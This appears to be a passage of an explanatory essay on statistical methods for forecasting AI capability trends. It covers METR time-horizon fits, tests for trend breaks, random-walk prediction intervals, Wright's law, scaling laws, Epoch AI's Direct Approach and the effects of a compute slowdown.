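"Base" is the ability a model gets from ordinary training, and "reasoning" is the boost from reasoning training. Each follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Since the two multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the total rising after base ability has flattened. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as its components flatten one after another, and levels off after the last. In their fit, the inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, anyone who extends the exponential assumes that a new breakthrough will arrive each time an old one is exhausted.

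The evidence for these curves was how closely they matched the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues measured this by mean squared error, the average of the squared misses. The simple S-curve scored 27 and METR's exponential 340, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. However, METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while the S-curve was fitted to minimise misses in minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds more than seven times as much to the total squared error as predicting 10 minutes for a model whose horizon was 5. The comparison therefore favours whichever curve follows the last few models most closely.

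Another result from Ge and colleagues shows that the scores are weak evidence about shape. They fitted a version of the two-part model with exponentials in place of S-curves. If γ₂ is close to zero, that version reduces to a plain exponential, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. It scored 2,875, more than eight times worse than METR's curve. Both could take the same shape, so the difference must come from the fitting method. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their model has more parameters. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they call for using later data to settle the question.

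Later data soon contradicted the simple curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, so a curve that passes near its 137 minutes must have a ceiling below twice that, about four and a half hours. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper, and even the lower end of its interval was above that ceiling. The November figure of 27 hours is about six times the ceiling, far more than the change of tasks could plausibly explain.

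The two-part model did somewhat better because it roughly matched METR's exponential until July 2026 before flattening. But doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 gives only about seven hours by November 2026, so both forecasts were too low. Progress could still plateau at a much higher level. It may well consist of stacked S-curves, as Ge and colleagues suggest, but then the forecast depends on how often new ones begin, and 15 horizons contain almost no information about that.

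### How to test for a change of pace

A line with a break always fits past data at least as well as a plain line, because the change in slope can be set to zero. An analyst who tries every possible break date will nearly always find one that looks impressive. A common safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the probability of the data under the fitted model. The lowest value wins. With 20 models, adding a break date and a second slope is worthwhile only if it makes the data more than 20 times as probable.

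A hindcast is a stricter test. Epoch AI ran a series of them in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

1. Choose the candidate curves. Epoch AI had eight, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One candidate had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

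2. Fit each curve to the early data only, with at least four or five points, and score its predictions of everything later.

3. Add the next observation, refit, and repeat until the data run out.

4. Compare the average errors. Epoch AI decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors up to six months ahead, so that it could not pick the most flattering distance afterwards.

5. Drop single observations, or blocks of them, and see whether the winner changes.

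Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways. In one, it drew straight lines between successive record-holders, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

On the first three measures, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several curves that bend smoothly upward did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The test is good evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence about which of these shapes to extend.

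A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could easily have gone undetected.

The cause of the break is also harder to establish than its date. Developers began using more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, and a regression on release dates cannot separate their effects.

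### Did Anthropic speed up after October 2025?

The most closely watched test of this type is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which asked whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The report's public argument centres on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased models as well as public ones.

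METR estimates that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes this as roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. Since a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, a slope 1.9 times as steep would cut a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months.

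The interval covers only the uncertainty within one version of the analysis. Across other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks that gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged the pace to be about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

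*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread still running in November 2026, offers another explanation for the gap. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI scores are fitted separately, each shows one break, at which the slope roughly doubled. OpenAI's came in 2024 with its first reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Anthropic's break could then be the same speed-up from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case AI assistance isn't needed to explain it. This would also explain the figure of 1.4, because an industry-wide baseline that starts in March 2024 already includes most of OpenAI's faster period.

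METR disagrees about the cause, at least for recent months. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Anthropic added a new and much better family of models, Mythos, to its line-up during the period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different subsets of models and found that a jump at Mythos combined with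 a slope 1.63 times as steep also matches the data well.

To see why this matters for a forecast, suppose the old slope was 15 points a year. A slope 1.9 times as steep puts the score 13.5 points above the old trend after one year and 27 points above it after two. A one-off jump of 13.5 points gives the same score after one year, but the gap then stays at 13.5 points. With only a year of data since the break, a steeper slope, a jump and a mixture of the two are difficult to tell apart.

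Outsiders can redo this part of the analysis because METR published the graph, but they can't redo the analysis behind the claim about causes. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss, but added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

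Future scores could help decide between the explanations. If Anthropic caught up with a training method, its scores should continue along the new line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is compounding, the slope should steepen again during 2027, and a test that allows only one break would miss the second break.

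## Putting a margin of error on a trend

Most statistics programs can draw a shaded band around a fitted line, but the band is usually too narrow to serve as a forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how AI coding agents are changing the software business, contains a typical example. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's time horizons and extends it to estimate when AI will reach a human workday, workweek, workmonth and workyear. Its band covers the middle 90% of results from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the models.

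Such a band shows how far the line would have moved if a somewhat different set of models had come out. It doesn't account for anything that could happen after the last data point. The paper acknowledges that its band covers only variation among the selected models, and it presents the dates as an extrapolation. It also omits models with horizons above 16 hours, a range in which METR considers measurements unreliable. But this rule removes only the highest points, so the newest models that remain are the weaker ones and the line may be too flat.

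### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

An ordinary regression describes the data as

y_t = a + b × t + e_t,

where y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon and e_t is noise, drawn afresh each time. Every deviation is then a one-off. If the latest model lands half a doubling above the line, the forecast for the next one is back on the line. Luck in measurement does behave like this, because a model that happens to suit the test's tasks doesn't pass its luck on. A real advance lasts. When a company finds a better training method, its next model starts from there.

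A random walk with drift describes lasting shocks:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

The drift μ is the average change per step, and n_t is a random shock that averages zero. Each value is the previous one plus μ and a shock, so after τ steps the level has moved by τ × μ plus the sum of τ shocks. Independent shocks partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of τ.

*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a set of course notes on forecasting, compares the fixed-line and random-walk models when the slope is known exactly. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling per quarter. Around the fixed line, the 95% interval is a factor of 2 in either direction, whether the forecast is for next quarter or four years from now. For the random walk, the interval starts at a factor of 2 next quarter and grows to 3.9 after one year and 15 after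 four.

In practice the slope is an estimate, and a regression's prediction band widens somewhat to allow for error in it. But the band doesn't account for shocks that accumulate over time. It also understates the error in the slope, because the regression treats several models in a row above the line as independent evidence, when one lasting shock may have caused them all.

A long series shows which model is better, because data with fading shocks cross the trend line often, while a random walk can stay on one side of it for years. In a short series the two are hard to distinguish, even though the choice greatly affects the margin of error. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) fitted one model with fading shocks and one with lasting shocks to the same series. Both matched the past plausibly, but the model with lasting shocks gave much wider intervals, which were also more realistic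 because the series rose sharply near its end.

### An error formula for Moore's law

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, rewrote Moore's law as a random walk with drift. They used a general version of the law, in which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and took the logarithm of the cost as y. The drift is therefore negative in their data, but the same mathematics works for a quantity that grows. Their forecast for τ steps ahead is

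ŷ = y_now + μ̂ × τ,

where μ̂ is the average of the last m steps. It starts from the latest observation, wherever that lies relative to a fitted line. The average step equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between have no effect on the central forecast.

The expected squared error, if the shocks are independent, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

K is the volatility, the standard deviation of the shock in a single step. The τ term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which would make the forecast uncertain even if we knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the drift. An average of m steps is typically off by K/√m. The forecast repeats that error at every step, so after τ steps the error is τ × K/√m. Squaring this gives K² × τ²/m.

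The two sources of error are equal when τ equals m. With eight quarters of data, new shocks cause most of the error in a forecast one year ahead, and error in the drift causes most of it four years ahead.

K is also estimated from the same few steps. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replaced the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails when data are scarce. When m = 8, a 95% interval then extends 2.36 standard deviations each way instead of the usual 1.96.

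In real data a good year often follows a good year, which makes the shocks autocorrelated. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each shock return in the next step:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θ × v_{t−1}.

Here v_t is a fresh shock and θ is the fraction of that shock that returns. This model keeps the same central forecast but widens the interval. With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the data, the error variance over long horizons is nearly twice what the simple formula gives for the same K, and the intervals are almost 40% wider on the logarithmic scale.

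### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with cost records for 66 technologies, including industrial chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household appliances, DNA sequencing and milk. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Most of the remaining 53 series are yearly and short, often with only 15 or 20 data points.

For each technology, they chose a past year, estimated the drift and volatility from the six years of data ending that year (m = 5), and forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual outcomes. Using more years of data for each estimate would have improved the forecasts but left fewer of them to test.

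The raw errors can't be compared directly across technologies, because a typical yearly shock was about 24% for transistors and 2% for milk. So Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the size their formula predicted for that technology and horizon. If the formula is right, the rescaled errors from all 53 technologies should follow a single Student's t distribution. They did when the formula assumed that shocks were correlated from year to year (θ = 0.63), but when it assumed independent shocks, the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

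The match in the overall size of the errors is weak evidence, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to produce it. But the same value also fitted the errors at nearly every horizon from one to 20 years, and the shape of their distribution matched too. Choosing θ to match the overall size did not guarantee either result. Averaging the values of θ estimated from individual technologies gave only 0.25, which was too low to be consistent with the errors. The higher value probably makes up for things the model leaves out, such as occasional changes in a technology's trend.

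Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although few series were long enough to test this. A forecaster at the time would probably have done a little worse at every range, because they could not have known which 53 technologies would keep improving.

How far ahead a forecast is useful also depends on its purpose. In 2013 solar modules cost 82 cents per watt, after falling by about 10% a year since 1980 with a volatility of 0.15. The formula with θ = 0.63 gives a median of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% interval from 2 cents to $1.13. That interval is too wide to set a budget, but the forecast gives only a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, which is enough for someone deciding whether solar power has a future. Over long periods the expected change grows in proportion to τ, while accumulated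 shocks grow with its square root. The direction of a steady trend therefore becomes more certain even as the range of possible levels widens.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production instead of time, and found similar accuracy (*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, 2017).

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a time horizon grows by 0.83 doublings a quarter, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Let K be 0.5 doublings, and suppose the forecaster has eight past steps and looks four quarters ahead.

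1. The central forecast is 4 × 0.83 = 3.3 doublings, or tenfold growth.

2. The error variance is 0.5² × (4 + 16/8) = 1.5, so the standard deviation is 1.22 doublings.

3. The 95% interval extends 2.36 × 1.22 = 2.9 doublings each way, a factor of about 7.4.

4. Dividing and multiplying tenfold growth by that factor gives an interval from 1.4-fold to 75-fold.

If the horizon starts at 27 hours, a year later it would be between 37 and about 2,000 hours, or roughly between a working week and a working year. Under the same distribution, it has a 72% chance of exceeding a working month of 160 hours.

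The table shows how the interval changes with the assumptions. K is 0.5 throughout, and the central forecast is always tenfold.

| Model | 95% interval for growth in one year |
|---|---|
| Fixed line with a known slope | 5-fold to 20-fold |
| Random walk, m = 8 | 1.4-fold to 75-fold |
| Random walk, m = 24 | 2.1-fold to 47-fold |
| Random walk, drift and volatility known exactly | 2.6-fold to 39-fold |
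| Random walk, m = 8, θ = 0.63 | 0.8-fold to 130-fold |

Tripling the data from two years to six narrows the interval by less than a quarter on the logarithmic scale. Even unlimited data would leave a range of 2.6-fold to 39-fold, because more history improves only the estimates of drift and volatility. The last row is approximate, since the formula for autocorrelated shocks is less accurate with few steps and the value of θ comes from yearly costs of other technologies. The lower end of that row's interval is below 1, which means no progress, since a record cannot fall.

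Chatfield suggests using 90% or perhaps 80% intervals, because the far tails depend most on the assumed shape of the distribution. In this example, the 80% interval runs from threefold to 34-fold, which is narrower than the earlier range of 1.4 to 75. He also warns against treating a wide interval as a failure, since intervals in practice are too narrow on average. In one of his examples, neural networks fitted to airline data made errors about twice as large on new data as on the data used to fit them.

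### Trying the formula on METR's series

The formula requires equal time steps, but AI models come out at irregular intervals. One solution is to record, at the end of each quarter, the longest horizon of any model released so far. From March 2024 to March 2026, these records were 4, 11, 19, 38, 60, 121, 214, 394 and 719 minutes in METR's data. The eight steps between them have an average of 0.94 doublings per quarter and a volatility of 0.24.

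A forecaster using the simple formula in March 2026 would have predicted a horizon of about 84 hours for the end of the year, with a 95% interval from 38 to 187. In November METR measured 27 hours, well below the interval, although the new tasks were harder, so this isn't a clean test.

A single doubtful measurement may explain the miss. The last value in the series, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, drops to 7 hours 11 minutes when the published tasks are excluded. With that value, the central forecast falls to 42 hours and the interval becomes 12 to 144 hours, which includes 27 hours. An error in the last observation affects the forecast more here than in a regression, because that observation is the forecast's starting point, one of the two values that determine the drift, and part of the estimate of K. If measurement noise is large, a weighted average of recent values is a safer starting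 point.

The volatility estimate of 0.24 also depends heavily on a single jump, from 4 to 11 minutes, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Without it, K falls to 0.12. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in this range are hardly more difficult for AI, so the jump may reflect the scale more than any sudden advance.

Evidence from other technologies suggests K should be higher. Farmer and Lafond found that costs that fell faster also fluctuated more. If that relationship held for a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months, K would be between 0.7 and 1.3 doublings a quarter, depending on which of their two fitted curves one uses. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their data, because such growth is nearly three times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, their fastest-improving technology. Still, a forecaster has better reasons to use 0.5 than 0.24.

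### Where AI data break the assumptions

Records are a biased sample. A model is more likely to set one if its test score happens to be too high, so the latest record tends to be too high, and a forecast that starts from it has the same error. Records also can't fall, which hides some of the volatility. The list of records is also incomplete. METR says its figures don't cover all of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

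Ho and colleagues also based their forecast on models that were the best at release. They found growth of 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Uncertainty in the slope alone puts the gain over three years between 1.35 and 2.0 units, and shocks in that period would widen the range. Ho and colleagues caution that their extrapolation doesn't account for what drives the trend, and that the trend may already have changed.

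Models from one developer share training methods, data and staff, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated models. All nine records in the quarterly series come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Resampling individual models, as in *The Customer Is the Builder*, treats them as independent and makes the error band too narrow. Resampling whole companies would account for the connection, but with only two companies it would give little information about the trend. Forecasters also can't make up for the lack of independent data by pooling many AI series, the way Farmer and Lafond pooled 53 technologies, because most benchmarks test the same few models and respond to the same advances.

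The most serious difficulty is that the drift can change. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened their window from 4 steps to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology's drift stays constant. They concluded that a forecaster should use all the available data, but for AI, older data may mislead. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which imply 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold growth per year. The confidence interval for the post-2023 figure is 107 to 161 days, while METR's earlier analysis of the whole period gave 162 to 223. A forecaster who quotes either interval therefore excludes the other window's estimate. The newer analysis is based on only 11 record-setting models.

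A random-walk interval can still contain the true path for a while after a change of this kind. Suppose a forecaster has 24 quarterly steps with a doubling time of seven months and K = 0.5, and the doubling time then falls permanently to 3.6 months. If no other shocks occur, the true path stays just inside the 95% interval for two years and is outside it by the third. Some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied also changed trend, so the errors they measured include the effect of such changes. But those errors reflect how often and how far trends shift in chemicals and hardware, and AI trends may be less stable.

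Chatfield doubts that any method can give a good interval when the underlying structure suddenly changes. He cites a study of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. Their forecasts differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Analysts normally count only the uncertainty about the future within their chosen model, which made up only about 20% of the total uncertainty in this case. He suggests, among other things, combining several plausible models instead of relying on the one that fits best. A forecaster of time horizons could give some weight to each of METR's three doubling times, which would produce a wider interval than any one of them alone.

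## Extrapolating from inputs instead of time

A trend fitted to time leaves out whatever causes the progress. If AI companies halved their chip orders tomorrow, extrapolating a doubling time of 3.6 months would still give the same forecast. The alternative is to relate performance to something that drives it, such as production or computing power, and then forecast the driver. This adds a second forecast that can go wrong, but it can show how a change in the driver would affect performance.

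### Wright's law

The oldest rule of this kind comes from a 1936 study of aircraft. Wright's law holds that the cost of making something falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. In logarithms,

y = a + ω × x,

where y is the log of the unit cost, x is the log of cumulative production and ω is a negative exponent. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^ω. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated ω at −0.38, so each doubling cuts the price by 23%.

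They tested Wright's law against Moore's law with hindcasts on 51 of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had used. Forecasting with Wright's law requires a figure for future production, and they used the actual figure, which nobody could have known at the time. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

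They were so close because production grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r while cost changes at a steady rate μ, both laws fit the data, with ω = μ/r. On a natural-log scale, cumulative solar production grew by 0.32 a year and the price fell by 0.12, which gives the exponent of −0.38. Adding up production over many years also smooths it, so cumulative production is almost interchangeable with time as a predictor. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.63 for production but only 0.21 for cumulative production.

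Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved and stayed there for ten years, Moore's law would still predict a final price of 30% of today's level, while Wright's law would predict 55%. We can't tell from past prices which law is right, partly because lower prices also raise demand and therefore production.

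Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, avoided this problem by using data on American military production in the Second World War. The war, rather than the price, determined how much the factories made. Production also rose and then fell over time, which, according to a seminar abstract from INET Oxford, allowed precise estimates of the separate effects of growing experience and the passage of time. Each explained roughly half of the fall in costs. With that split, the solar price in the example would fall to about 40% of today's level.

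### Why steady growth hides the cause

AI forecasters face the same difficulty with computing power, or compute. Suppose a model's time horizon h depends on its training compute C and on everything else that improves with time t:

log h = a + b × t + c × log C.

If compute grows at a steady rate, then log C = g × t (plus a constant), and the slope of log h against time is b + c × g. The data determine only this sum. A forecaster who attributes all progress to compute can fit the past as well as one who attributes none to it, and their forecasts will differ only once g changes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is steady enough to cause this problem.

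Irregular growth would help, since Lafond and colleagues showed that an analyst can estimate an input's effect more precisely when its past growth varied more. Analysts can also compare models of the same age that used different amounts of compute. Developers often train a family of models with the same methods at several sizes, and any difference within the family must come from compute and data.

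*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) did this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. Within both families, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude, but it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive evidence.

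### Scaling laws and effective compute

Their result is an example of a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to computing power, data or model size. The best-known one comes from researchers at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models in 2022 and tested their formula by building a model called Chinchilla. It is

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β).

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can predict human text perfectly. A and B are fitted constants, and the exponents α and β are 0.34 and 0.28.

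Because the exponents are small, reducing the loss takes large increases in parameters and data. Halving the second term takes 2^(1/0.34) = 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about 91 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, an increase of that size takes 2.8 years.

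This calculation assumes that training methods stay the same, but algorithms improve over time, so reaching the same loss takes less computation. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If each year physical compute grows fivefold and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year, and the 91-fold increase takes only 1.6 years.

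Whitfill and colleagues estimated the figure of 3.5 by treating algorithmic progress as whatever compute couldn't explain. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.45, this requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold. If physical compute grows fourfold, algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 3.5. Because the estimate is a remainder, it includes the errors in all the other figures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year.

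### From a scaling law to a date

In 2023 Epoch AI used the Chinchilla formula to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI called its method the Direct Approach because it extrapolates the loss itself, whereas Cotra's 2020 model was based on the computing power of brains. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* says the method's crucial assumption is that an AI is as good as a human at a task if a judge can't tell their work apart. Epoch AI chose writing scientific papers as the task because it expected AI to become transformative by automating science.

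The following steps lead from there to a date. The numbers come from Epoch AI, except that the first four steps use a single paper's length instead of Epoch's range of values.

1. Decide how much text the AI must produce before a human expert can reliably tell that a machine wrote it. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long.

2. Allow for imperfect judges. Epoch AI guessed that a human needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so the ideal judge must need about 105 tokens.

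3. Turn this into a loss. The distance from the floor, L − E, is the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9 = 2.2 units of evidence, so the loss can be at most 2.2/105 = 0.021 above the floor.

4. Use the scaling law to find the smallest training run that achieves this. It comes to a few times 10^30 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26.

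5. Project the effective compute available each year by multiplying spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. For 2023, $61 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation over the uncertain inputs, recording the year in which supply first exceeds the requirement.

Epoch AI also lowered its estimate of the compute required, because AI might transform science without imitating scientists. It gave less weight to amounts of compute that past training runs had already used without transformative results.

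The weakness is in the first two steps. Halving the distance to the floor takes 91 times the compute, so doubling the amount of text the judge must read does too. Epoch AI had no reliable data on the human slowdown factor, which it called perhaps the most subjective of its parameters. It set the 15th percentile at about 10 and the 85th at 290. With everything else fixed, the compute requirement differs by more than nine orders of magnitude between those two values. The forecast therefore depends more on a guess about how quickly people spot machine-written text than on the scaling law. Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in DeepMind's published data, and according to Convergence Analysis, correcting for them would bring the forecast date forward.

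The median date was initially about 2036. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its assumptions about the growth of spending and algorithmic efficiency, and the published median is now 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 10% chance after 2084. Epoch AI describes this as the output of an extrapolation, not its overall view.

### Other people's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) and 89 experts. Some of its questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, so Hadshar and the institute put the participants' answers into the 2023 version of the model.

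| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6–4.5-fold | 1.2–1.6-fold | 1.4–1.7-fold |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Spending growth made the most difference. It is also the easiest input to check, because Epoch AI now estimates that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, or by 250%. The superforecasters' figures are averages out to 2050, but actual growth in the early years was far above them and well above Epoch AI's range.

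The tournament also shows how much a model's structure can matter. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly for the chance of a year with more than 15% world economic growth by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%. Some of the difference comes from defining the outcome differently, but most of these forecasters evidently didn't believe that enough compute would by itself transform the economy, a doubt they could not express through the model's inputs.

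### Six routes to a benchmark score

A forecast of next year's benchmark scores is much easier to check than a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Each method started from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some predicted the score directly with an S-curve. Others first predicted a general measure of capability with a straight line, then used an S-curve to predict the score from that measure.

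One general measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

Pimpale and colleagues ran hindcasts on 38 models and six benchmarks, splitting the models into four groups by release date. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for the best models of their time.

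| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date did better than compute on both two-step routes. This is weaker evidence against using inputs than it seems, because the date can stand in for both compute and algorithms as long as both grow steadily, while a compute figure leaves algorithms out. Among all models, including small ones that were never the best, compute predicted scores considerably better than the date did. The tests also covered few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so we can infer little from the ranking about forecasts several years ahead.

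For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from the date, then benchmark scores from Elo. This method came second in the test, but they chose it because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating, while companies no longer publish training compute. They forecast that by January 2026, models in a simple scaffold would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and models in the best scaffolds would solve 87%.

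The first forecast was much too low. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the benchmark's developers ran current models in one simple scaffold, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8%. The second forecast was somewhat too high, since the top score in a comparison Anthropic published in November 2025 was 80.9%, for the same model.

The forecasts put the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds at 33 points, but it was actually about four. When Pimpale and colleagues wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did score much lower in their scaffold (about 33%) than in the best public one (62%). Developers have since trained models to reason at length and use tools, which probably made much of the extra software unnecessary. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out such training and might be too conservative.

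Their dates show the same pattern. They expected the best scaffolds to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced on 7 April, scored 93.9%. For simple scaffolds, they expected 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 97% with a simple scaffold by September 2026.

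These comparisons are approximate because test conditions differ. In Epoch AI's runs, upgrading the scaffold, test environment and token limits in February 2026 raised models' scores significantly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed", with errors in an estimated 5–10% of its problems.

### What a slowdown would do

Suppose the growth of training compute halves on the logarithmic scale, from fivefold a year to √5, or about 2.2-fold. If a share s of past progress came from compute and the rest continues as before, the doubling time D becomes

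D / (1 − s/2).

The doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 7.2 months if all progress comes from compute, and to 4.8 months if half does. The table shows the effect on a time horizon that starts at 27 hours.

| Share of progress from compute | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Wait for a 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.2 months | 86 hours | 18.5 months |
| Half | 4.8 months | 153 hours | 12.3 months |
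| None | 3.6 months | 270 hours | 9.2 months |

Algorithmic progress may also slow when compute grows more slowly, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth of compute for experiments. Halving the growth of all compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, as in the first row. When they counted research staff as a separate input, using estimates for OpenAI, the growth of the time horizon fell by about 45% instead of 50%. Neither version allows for AI researchers speeding up progress without more compute.

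Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and delayed the date at 80% success by seven years. The most distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. The dates are now outdated because they assume the old seven-month doubling time, but the pattern of delays doesn't depend on that assumption.

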